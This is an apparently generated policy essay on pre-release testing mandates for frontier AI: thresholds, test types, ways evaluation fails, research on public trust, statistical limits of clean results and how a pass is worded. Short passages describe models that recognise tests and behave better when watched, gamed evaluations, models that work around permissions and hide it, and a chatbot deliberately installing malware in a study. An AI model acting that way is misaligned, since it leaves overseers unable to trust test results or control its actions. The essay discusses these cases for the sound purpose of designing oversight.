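# Designing pre-deployment AI testing mandates that keep public legitimacy after a failure

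## What a testing mandate is and how one can fail

A testing mandate legally requires an AI developer, the company that trains and releases a model, to have an outside evaluator test a new model before release. The evaluator is a government body or another organisation outside the company. The mandate applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model passes if the finding after testing allows its release.

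Some models that pass will still do serious harm. Suppose that one in twenty new frontier models carries a serious hazard and that evaluators catch nine in ten of those. Out of 200 models, ten would be hazardous, and evaluators would stop nine and pass one. These rates are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but any imperfect test will eventually pass a hazardous model. If the public abandons the mandate when that happens, it will no longer protect anyone from later models.

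Lawmakers also have to define which models count as frontier models, and they have mostly done so by computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the thresholds. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the developer had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The European Union applies its heavier duties to models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and its AI Office can designate smaller models individually. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold and around fifteen more between the American and European thresholds.

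Computing power is only a stand-in for danger. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he warned that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that a law based on model size could give the public "a false sense of security".

### What evaluators test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. To test for a biological hazard, an evaluator might ask the model expert-level questions about pathogens, or give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless laboratory procedure. To test for a cyber hazard, the evaluator can build a copy of a company network and count the machines the model breaks into. The results depend heavily on the evaluator's effort, because a model that fails on the first try may succeed on the fiftieth, or with better tools, or once someone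 has removed its training to refuse. A careful evaluator tries all of these before reporting that a capability is absent.

Safeguard tests measure how well the developer's protections stop people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities. These protections include the model's trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on suspicious accounts. Testers try to get past them and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed (three divided by the number of attempts). Ten million attempts by real users could still produce nearly ten thousand successes, and real users will also think of attacks that the testers did not.

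Tests of the model's own conduct examine how it behaves when no user is malicious. An evaluator might give the model an ordinary office task, access to files and email, and an obstacle such as a missing permission, then check whether it stops and asks or works around the obstacle and hides having done so. The weak point of these tests is test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluator learns little about its behaviour elsewhere.

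A pass can rest on a combination of these results. A model may know a great deal about pathogens and still pass because its safeguards worked during testing, and public safety then depends on those safeguards continuing to work. Evaluators also choose what to focus on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI focuses mainly on capabilities that bear on national security, so a clean result from its tests leaves many other questions unanswered.

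### How a duty to test differs from its neighbours

Public debate often runs testing together with licensing, auditing and disclosure, which put quite different burdens on a developer.

Licensing makes release illegal until an authority permits it. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023, and the MONITOR Act, one of the three frontier AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026, would introduce it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A licensing authority will normally want test results, but a legislature can adopt licensing or testing alone. It could let the authority grant licences on paperwork alone or, as the Massachusetts Senate has proposed, require a test without giving the state power to act on the findings.

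An audit of company practices examines the company but doesn't test its models. Illinois requires one every year, and *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it mainly checks whether developers follow their own safety guidelines and make the disclosures the law requires. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection of brake lights and wipers, and the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Fowler was arguing against the Massachusetts evaluations, but his comparison is fair. A developer with weak guidelines could follow them fully, pass the audit, and still release a dangerous model.

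A duty to disclose leaves testing to the developer but requires it to publish what it does. California's S.B. 53, for example, requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and state whether they used an outside evaluator, though they don't have to use one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning: companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws, supports starting with disclosure because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The main objection is that the developer still judges its own product. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired part of the work on the EU's code of practice, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

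So far, lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure over compulsory outside evaluation. CSIS reports that New York's bill originally required outside evaluation but dropped it after fierce industry opposition, and that California's bill added the same requirement in July 2025 but dropped it before the final text. Illinois kept a compulsory role for outsiders through the yearly audit.

### Where testing is required

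In the United States, all federal oversight of AI is formally voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 set up a review framework but did not make it mandatory, which Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, regards as its main failing. A White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight followed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary too. The six signatories have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

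Massachusetts could become the first state to require independent evaluation of the models themselves, but only the Senate has passed the provision, and it lapses if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

| Jurisdiction | Outside testing of frontier models, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US federal | Voluntary: CAISI agreements with five developers; three bills proposed |
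| California | Optional: developers disclose whether they used an outside evaluator |
| New York | Optional: the same disclosure rule as California |
| Illinois | Required for company practices: a yearly outside audit |
| Massachusetts | Proposed: outside evaluation at least every 120 days, not tied to release |
| European Union | Evaluation required, but the developer may do it; a voluntary code adds outsiders, with exceptions |
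| United Kingdom | Voluntary: the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers |
| China | Security assessment and registration required before many public launches, mainly concerned with content |

China comes closest to a binding check before release. Its August 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The assessment mainly covers forbidden content, especially political content, so it offers limited guidance on weapons, cyberattacks or models that act against instructions.

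Binding outside tests for those hazards therefore have almost no track record, too little to learn from it how the public responds when a model that passed later causes a disaster. Most of the evidence has to come from industries that have tested their products for decades, such as drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars and building materials. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a vaccine, can perform better when it is being tested, and AI developers replace their main products much more often than drug makers do, sometimes every few months.

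### Ways to fail

A failure is serious harm caused by a model that had passed the required tests. Many AI disasters would fall outside that definition. For example, if a model below the computing threshold for testing helps a poisoner, the law covered too few models, but no evaluator made a mistake.

The simplest failure is a miss, in which evaluators test for a hazard that is present and do not find it. They may have given the model ten attempts at a task that a criminal later had it try a thousand times, or users may have connected the model to a tool that did not exist at the time of the test. Competent evaluators acting in good faith can still miss a hazard, and the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of models they test.

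An out-of-scope harm is one that nobody asked the evaluators to look for. Current American state laws and bills set high thresholds for catastrophe, typically more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control. The EU's code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under a mandate built on the American definitions, a model that deepened the delusions of thousands of users, one at a time, could pass every required test. A precedent from medicine is thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s that caused severe birth defects, which drug makers did not routinely test for at the time.

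A gamed test gives a good result because someone or something manipulated it. A developer might train the model on the evaluator's questions, or submit a more cautious version than the one it later releases. Volkswagen did the equivalent with diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. A model that can recognize a test can also behave better during it without anyone at the company intending this, which makes blame much harder to assign.

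Finally, evaluators may find and report a hazard, and the person with the power to decide may still approve the model's release. This can be a scandal if the reason was a launch date or pressure from a minister. It can also be a defensible risk, because a model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them. OpenAI's complaint about the Massachusetts proposal is that reviews would delay models useful for defence. If such a risk turns out badly, much depends on whether the officials wrote down their reasons beforehand.

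When the harm occurs, nobody may know which of these failures has happened. A gamed test looks like a miss until investigators compare the tested model with the released one or find signs that the model recognised the test.

Testing incidents are a separate category, in which a model causes harm or breaks into a system during the test itself, before anyone has passed it. Ziosi lists unauthorised access to external databases among the AI risks that have moved from hypothesis to documented fact. If a model does that while an evaluator is running it with a live internet connection, the complaint is about how the evaluator contained the model, because the evaluator had not yet reached a verdict. The test still exposes the hazard, but someone outside it is harmed.

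### Trust and legitimacy

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a body's judgement without checking it themselves. Legitimacy is public acceptance that the body has the right to decide, even when it has decided wrongly. A failure can destroy one without destroying the other, though people use the words almost interchangeably.

The American review framework shows how trust and legitimacy can separate. The administration had still not published the framework in October 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and could not establish which models it covered. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on broad executive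 discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A critic could share all these complaints about secrecy and unchecked power and still think CAISI's scientists excellent judges of whether a model is dangerous, which would be trust without legitimacy. Now suppose that Congress had enacted the same framework openly, and that a model cleared under it then caused a catastrophe. Many people would stop trusting the evaluator's judgment, but they might still want that evaluator, and not the developers, to decide about the next model. A mandate needs this kind of legitimacy to survive a failure.

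The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard definition of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) as a generalised perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some socially constructed system of norms, values and beliefs. The word "generalised" matters most for a testing mandate, because Suchman meant an overall judgement that can outlast a particular bad event, though it depends on the history of such events. On this account, one failure need not destroy a mandate's legitimacy, but a string of them probably would.

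The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished public acceptance based on participation, because people had a say, from acceptance based on results, because the policy works. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added a third factor, whether the process linking the two is competent, open and accountable. Schmidt argued that participation and results can partly make up for each other, but that a good process cannot make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or secretive process damages both.

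Applied to testing, this suggests that different kinds of failure will do different damage. A miss counts against a mandate's results, but the mandate keeps some legitimacy if participation was wide and the process was clean. An out-of-scope harm raises the question of who chose the scope and whether the people now harmed had any part in it. A known hazard allowed through in private is probably the worst case, because the public learns of the bad result and the bad process at the same time. Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about European institutions, not product safety, so this ordering is a hypothesis to check against what people did after failures elsewhere.

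## Estimate what a failure will do to public trust

How much trust an evaluator loses after a failure depends on what people believed about it beforehand and what they think went wrong. Psychologists have studied both, mostly by giving people a story about a failure and asking what they now think. There is less evidence from real agencies, and much of it concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Nearly all of this research measures trust, not whether people would still accept an agency's right to decide.

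### Bad news outweighs good news

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes a survey in which 103 college students imagined living near a nuclear power plant. They rated how much each of 45 hypothetical news events would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news changed their trust much more than good news did. News that officials had covered up a safety problem greatly lowered trust, while news of a year without safety problems raised it very little. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained legal authority to shut the plant down.

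Slovic gives several reasons. An accident or a lie is a definite event, while good management mostly consists of things not happening. People also tend to find bad news more believable than good news, and once they distrust managers, they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

The survey probably overstates what one failure would do to an agency that people know well. In the survey's archived record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, Slovic (1998) explains that respondents rated each event as though it were the only one, so they had no good record to set against the bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the nuclear or food industry.

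### What one miss should do to belief

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose that sound evaluators miss 10% of hazardous models, that lax ones miss 50%, and that the public starts out 20% sure that its evaluator is lax. The figures are invented for illustration. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the belief that people should hold after one miss:

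P(lax | one miss) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

Now suppose people also know of five hazardous models that the evaluator caught. A lax evaluator catches each with probability 0.5 and a sound one with probability 0.9, so:

P(lax | one miss, five catches) = (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5⁵) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 6%

| What the public knows | Belief that the evaluator is lax |
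|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One miss | 56% |
| One miss and five catches | 6% |
| Two misses and five catches | 25% |
| Two misses and no catches | 86% |

A lax evaluator is five times as likely as a sound one to miss a given hazardous model, but a sound evaluator is only 1.8 times as likely as a lax one to catch it. Even someone with no bias towards bad news would therefore need to see nearly three catches to regain the trust they lost after one miss.

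How much a miss damages trust depends heavily on how often people expect a sound evaluator to miss hazardous models. If officials have led them to think that a sound evaluator misses only 1% of them, then after the same record of one miss and five catches, they will think there is a 29% chance that their evaluator is lax, instead of 6%.

The 6% also depends on people having heard of the catches and believing in them, which is a strong assumption. When an evaluator catches a hazard, the developer repairs or shelves the model and nothing newsworthy happens, whereas a miss makes the news by itself. If people don't know about the catches, or dismiss them as officials advertising their own work, their belief stays at 56%. An evaluator could also inflate its record by announcing "catches" of models that were never hazardous, so outsiders need some way to check that the hazards were real.

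The calculation also assumes that each model is an independent trial. But an evaluator that is good at finding biological hazards may miss cyber hazards, in which case catching five biological hazards is weak evidence that it will catch the next cyber hazard. The calculation also ignores severity, so a miss that kills a thousand people counts the same as one that kills nobody, and the public will not see it that way. Bayes' rule describes what a careful reasoner should conclude about the evaluator's quality, but real people will also be frightened, angry or grieving, and some will adopt a politician's view.

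### Mistakes and dishonesty

People react differently to incompetence and dishonesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* with business students who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter told the applicant she had been accused of filing a tax return at her last job that understated a client's income. In one version, she was accused of doing so because she did not know the tax rules, and in another, of doing so on purpose. She then either took responsibility and apologised or denied the accusation.

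A pilot study with 71 other students measured how much hearsay accusations lowered willingness to hire the applicant, before she had replied. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after an accusation of incompetence and from 4.84 to 2.00 after an accusation of dishonesty.

The 200 students in the first main experiment never found out whether she was guilty. The 444 students in the second also read a ruling from the state accountancy board that declared her guilty or innocent. The table gives average scores out of seven, using only the guilty rulings.

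| Accusation | Her response | Willingness to hire, no ruling | Willingness to hire, ruled guilty | Perceived integrity, ruled guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Apology | 4.56 | 4.21 | 4.60 |
| Incompetence | Denial | 4.22 | 2.85 | 2.62 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 3.57 | 4.07 | 2.63 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 4.45 | 2.82 | 2.72 |

Without a ruling, an apology worked slightly better than a denial for incompetence, and a denial worked clearly better for dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes do badly, so an admitted mistake doesn't prove incompetence. Most people think only dishonest people do dishonest things, so they take an admission of dishonesty as proof of a dishonest character.

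A guilty ruling reversed the advantage of denial. Students were then more than a point less willing to hire an applicant who had denied the accusation, whether it was of a mistake or of deliberate cheating. Denial also made a failure of competence look like a failure of integrity. An applicant who had falsely denied a mistake scored 2.62 for perceived integrity, about the same as one who had cheated on purpose and admitted it.

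Denial may work better for organisations when nobody has issued a ruling. Fuoli and colleagues (2017) extended the question from individuals to companies and found that denial repaired trust in an accused company better than an apology did, even when there was strong evidence of guilt. An evaluator accused of a failure will therefore be tempted to deny fault. A mandate can weaken that temptation by guaranteeing an investigation that publishes its finding, because an official ruling could then contradict the denial.

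Neither response repaired trust fully. After an accusation of incompetence and an apology, willingness to hire recovered to 4.56, below the 5.28 the pilot group gave before any accusation. The setting is also very different from AI testing, because students briefly judged a stranger who had harmed nobody they knew. Kim and colleagues did not test responses that only organisations can make, such as firing people or adding rules and oversight committees, but they suggest doing so.

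Still, their account of why people judge the two kinds of failure differently applies to evaluators too. People are likely to see a good-faith miss as a mistake, but to see dishonesty when officials privately let a known hazard through. The Bayes example shows why dishonesty does so much more damage to trust. Suppose the public thinks there is a 6% chance that the evaluator with one miss and five catches is lax, and investigators then discover that its officials hid a warning. If lax evaluators are 30 times as likely as sound ones to do this (another invented figure), that probability rises to 66%. If people also stop believing in the five catches, because the same officials reported them, it reaches 97%.

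The two versions of the accusation involved the same tax return and differed only in the explanation. After an AI disaster, people will likewise argue over whether the evaluators overlooked the hazard or ignored it. A record made before release, showing what the evaluators found and whom they told, can settle that argument and will persuade far more people than a statement made afterwards.

### From one AI system to the others

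An evaluator passes many models, so it matters whether one model's failure makes people distrust the others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, with predictions and methods registered in advance. In one experiment, participants read a news story, based on a real case, about the state of Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

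Participants expected the second algorithm to fail more than the second person, by 5.32 to 4.84 on a seven-point scale. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample that read about a different benefits error (4.81 to 4.30) and among technology workers who read about false accusations of fraud (5.30 to 4.78). Knowing more about AI did not reduce it. The gap seems to exist mainly because people think algorithms are much alike. When participants read that the algorithms had been trained by different contractors and shared few similarities, it shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance.

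Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, they rated its likelihood of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone.

Both remedies have limits for a testing mandate. In the oversight experiment, the first algorithm had failed with no person in charge, so adding a person in the second case was an improvement. When a model that passed testing causes harm, people learn that human checking did not prevent it, so promising more of it may not impress them. An evaluator can tell the public that models differ, but only if the differences are relevant to the failure, and two models from different developers may both have passed the same weak test.

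Longoni and colleagues also measured trust in a government body. Participants read that a county police department's algorithm, or an employee, had failed to prevent child abuse, then rated how much they would trust another police department that used an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of seven for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person. However, some participants would have disliked using an algorithm for this work even before reading about a failure, and no comparison group read about an algorithm that worked. Expecting the second algorithm to fail accounted for only 0.36 points of the 1.5-point gap.

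Later studies mostly support the basic finding. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, ran four more experiments and again found that people generalise more widely from AI errors than from comparable human errors. They suggest a different cause, people's belief that AI cannot learn from its mistakes. If they are right, showing what a developer changed after a failure may help more than insisting that other models are different. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, report that the severity and timing of an AI system's mistakes both affect how willing people are to rely on it.

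*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested deliberate misconduct instead of error, which is closer to the case of a model that acts against instructions. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that intentionally downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the chatbot's misconduct made participants think worse of chatbot assistants in general, and the human's made them think worse of human personal assistants. The two effects did not differ significantly, which the researchers acknowledge is in tension with Longoni's results. The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant and asked about all AIs and all humans. Participants still thought worse of AIs in general, but a human assistant's misconduct did not affect their view of humans in general.

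Participants in these experiments judged AI systems or the organisations using them. No evaluator had cleared any of the systems beforehand, so the results only suggest how distrust might spread to an evaluator after a failure. One bad model will probably make people suspicious of other models that the same evaluator passed, including those from developers that did nothing wrong. People might also support testing more in general but trust the evaluators less.

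### Trust in the FDA and the part that politics plays

The FDA is the closest existing example of an established evaluator with a long public record. In October 2022, Feldman, Rand and colleagues (2024, *Trust in the Food and Drug Administration*) surveyed 2,021 American adults from an opt-in online panel, with quotas for party affiliation. Respondents rated their confidence in four aspects of the agency from 1 (no confidence) to 4 (the highest confidence). Confidence was highest in its expertise in health, science and medicine (3.06), and lower in whether it follows the rules (2.82), acts in the public's best interests (2.79) and is competent and effective (2.78).

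The average of the four was 2.87. Doctors scored 3.09, the pharmaceutical industry 2.57 and Congress, the lowest, 2.10. Respondents who called themselves liberal gave the FDA 3.16 and self-described conservatives gave it 2.53, a wider gap than the one between doctors and drug companies. Mistrust was also more common among women, rural residents, people in worse health, people dissatisfied with their own health care, people who paid little attention to health news and people without children under 18. After adjustment for the other traits, women's odds of reporting a higher level of trust were about 26% lower than men's.

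People seem to judge the FDA together with other scientific agencies, and general cynicism about government does not explain the pattern well. When Feldman and colleagues controlled for other attitudes, trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health strongly predicted trust in the FDA, while trust in Congress or the president barely predicted it. People may come to judge an AI evaluator in the same way.

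It is much harder to say how far past failures caused the mistrust. By October 2022 the FDA had issued pandemic emergency authorisations for hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma on weak data, amid complaints of political pressure. It had also approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against the advice of its own outside experts. A conservative who distrusted the agency might have been reacting to any of these decisions, to its vaccine policy or to what party leaders said about it. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. It also can't show what happened to trust in 2004, when the manufacturer withdrew the painkiller Vioxx. That would require answers to the same question from before and after the withdrawal, broken down by party.

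Claims about the FDA's more recent standing have a similar problem. *Trust in the FDA is collapsing* (Sonnenfeld, Ranney and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of trust to inconsistent decisions, including abrupt reversals over Moderna's flu vaccine, and urges the next commissioner to resist political interference. It includes no polling that shows public trust has collapsed, and its examples mainly concern companies, investors and patients with rare diseases. In November 2025, Axios' *The FDA's self-fulfilling prophecy trap* reported criticism from experts, watchdog groups and some conservatives that the agency was departing from its established procedures. A health department spokesman replied that no FDA had been as transparent. Chris Meekins, an analyst who served as a health official in the first Trump administration, argued that the agency's new leaders had created the impression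 that people distrusted it.

Most of this recent criticism concerns irregular procedures and political appointees, and very little of it is about approved drugs that turned out to be dangerous. An AI evaluator could therefore lose trust in much the same way without missing a hazard. The FDA evidence shows only that trust at any one time differs greatly with political views. Nobody can tell from a single survey how many points trust fell because of a particular failure.

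### What to measure before any failure

An evaluator that begins polling only after a disaster will have no earlier results for comparison. Pollsters could see confidence in AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine fall during the 2021 suspensions because they had asked about it before. Schneider (2024), in *Survey*, quotes Feldman as urging the FDA to track public opinion and develop and test outreach strategies.

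*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) draws on a nationally representative 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that measured trust in the government to control AI, trust in AI companies and trust in the technology separately. People were more likely to support regulation if they trusted the government more or saw greater risks from AI, and less likely if they trusted the companies more. A failure could therefore raise support for a mandate by making AI seem more dangerous, or lower it by making the government seem less able to control AI, and we don't know which effect would be larger.

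The policies in that survey were slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, so the answers do not settle whom the public wants to test models. A designer needs to ask that directly. A poll that finds wide support for "safety testing" isn't enough, because someone can want tests and distrust everyone available to run them. The baseline questions could be worded like this:

- Who should test the most capable AI models before release: a government body, an independent private organisation, the company that made the model, or some combination?
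- How confident are you that the evaluator is expert, is effective, follows its own rules and acts in the public interest? (These are the four FDA measures, scored separately.)
- Out of 100 dangerous models, how many do you think the evaluator would miss?
- Can you name a dangerous model that the evaluator stopped?
- If the evaluator passed a model that later caused serious harm, should it still decide whether the next model can be released?

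Answers to the third and fourth questions supply the values assumed in the Bayes example. The last question measures legitimacy, and designers should watch it most closely. Before any failure, researchers can also randomly vary the wording so that some respondents read about an honest miss and others about a hidden warning. The difference between the two groups' answers would give a first estimate for an actual AI evaluator, which the experiments on accountants and benefits algorithms can't provide.

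Separating the effects of a failure on trust from those of party politics requires a comparison. Suppose that trust in the evaluator falls from 60% to 48% after a disaster, while trust in an uninvolved aviation regulator falls from 62% to 57%. If the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the failure lowered trust in the evaluator by about seven points, and the other five reflect a general decline. Pollsters should then look at each party's supporters separately. If trust hardly changes among the governing party's supporters but falls by fourteen points among the opposition's, politics has shaped the reaction, though the failure may still have triggered it.

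Samples need to be large enough to show this. With random samples of 2,000 people before and after, chance alone can produce an apparent change of about three points, or nearly six among 600 supporters of one party. Interviewing the same people each time reduces this noise and shows who changed their minds. Pollsters should use the same wording in every round and repeat the survey several times before any failure. With only one earlier reading, they cannot tell a sudden fall from a decline already under way.

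## Decide what a pass certifies and check that it holds in use

Evaluators lose far more trust after missing a problem if people expected them to miss almost nothing. Lawmakers shape that expectation, often years before anything goes wrong, when they choose the wording evaluators use to announce a pass. They should limit that wording to what testing can establish, which is less than most people would guess.

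### How little a clean result proves

The rule for failed attacks on safeguards, three divided by the number of attempts, works for any kind of clean result. Suppose evaluators put a model through n trials and none ends badly. If the true rate of bad outcomes is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians then ask how high p could be before a clean run became surprising, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

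p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. If people use the model in similar ways ten million times a day, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 bad outcomes every day.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Bad outcomes a day in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
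| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Many bad outcomes also cause no harm, because the person who gets a dangerous answer never acts on it. But to be 95% confident of fewer than one bad outcome a day, evaluators would need 30 million clean trials, and a person or program would have to check each result.

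The formula also gives too low an upper limit on the model's failure rate, because its assumptions don't hold in practice. A thousand prompts from a team of five testers may be variations on fifty ideas. If every variation on an idea gives the same result, the team has in effect run only fifty trials, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 6%.

Users aren't a random sample either. Someone who wants a bad outcome keeps trying, and at a rate of 0.3%, a person who makes 500 independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. That person can then post the method online, so harm may be absent for months and then appear all at once. Meanwhile, the developer may have connected the model to new tools or loosened its filters. A trial also counts as clean only if the grader would have noticed the harm, and a grader might well miss a subtle flaw in a long program. So 3/n is the minimum uncertainty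 after a clean test, and the real uncertainty is usually larger.

### Expect at least one miss

Suppose that evaluators test 15 dangerous models over five years and have a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch all 15 is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. They therefore have a 79% chance of missing at least one and a 45% chance of missing two or more.

| Probability of catching each dangerous model | Expected misses out of 15 | Chance of at least one miss |
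|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 96% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 79% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 14% |

The 15 models and the catch rates are assumptions. Still, evaluators would have to catch 99.3% of dangerous models to bring the chance of missing any below one in ten, and I know of no field where testers do that well against hazards they have never seen.

Some missed models will do no harm. If only half of them cause serious harm, the chance of at least one failure in the five years is 54%. Misses may also come in clusters, because a blind spot that hides a hazard in one model will probably hide it in similar ones. Clustering raises the chance of five years without a miss, but also the chance of four or five misses in quick succession.

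To estimate how often an evaluator catches hazards, a government could pay a separate team to build models with hidden hazards and submit them under ordinary names. If the evaluator found 18 out of 20, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and planted hazards may be easier to find than natural ones. But publishing even a rough figure early would prepare people for some misses.

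### Word the pass to match the evidence

"Safe" is the worst word officials can use to describe a system that passes. The first serious harm will prove them wrong, and they will look as though they either lied or never understood their own tests. They will also be tempted to defend the word, and in hiring experiments by Kim and colleagues, a false denial made an honest mistake look like dishonesty.

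"No evidence found of a serious hazard" is more accurate, and it remains true even if testing missed a hazard. But a lazy evaluator can say it as truthfully as a thorough one, because an afternoon of casual questions will uncover almost no hazards.

Stating a level of assurance fixes this because readers can then see how hard the evaluators looked and what they took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four such levels for audits of whole companies, but the lowest is close to today's pre-release tests of a single model.

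| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditors | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside use of the system with filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
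| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's workings, company records and staff | Auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
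| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The main change is between the second and third levels. At the first two, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but largely assume the company is not deceiving them. At the third they start to test that assumption, and at the fourth they no longer make it. Brundage and colleagues compare the fourth level to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

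In January 2026 they judged that only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second by the middle of the year and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that some professions would not call a first-level review an audit. A legislature that mandated the third level today would be requiring something nobody has done yet.

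The assurance levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how dangerous the model is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Most people who see "level 2" on a product will take it for a safety grade, so the level should never appear without the auditor's conclusion.

Put together, a pass might read like this, with invented figures:

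> Evaluators tested version 4.2 for six weeks with its safeguards switched on (limited assurance). Trained testers made 300 separate attempts to get help with a biological attack. None succeeded, but up to 1% of similar attempts still could. Evaluators did not test for harm to users' mental health. In 40% of the conduct tests, the model wrote that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence. This finding lapses if the developer changes the safeguards or gives the model new tools. Evaluators expect to miss about one dangerous model in ten.

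The sentence about lapsing is based on another proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A material change in any of these would automatically downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Deciding what counts as material is difficult. Developers adjust their models constantly, and as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreement yet on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review.

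### How Volkswagen passed

Such conditions would catch a developer that sold a different model from the one it submitted, but they would not have caught Volkswagen, which sold the cars regulators had approved.

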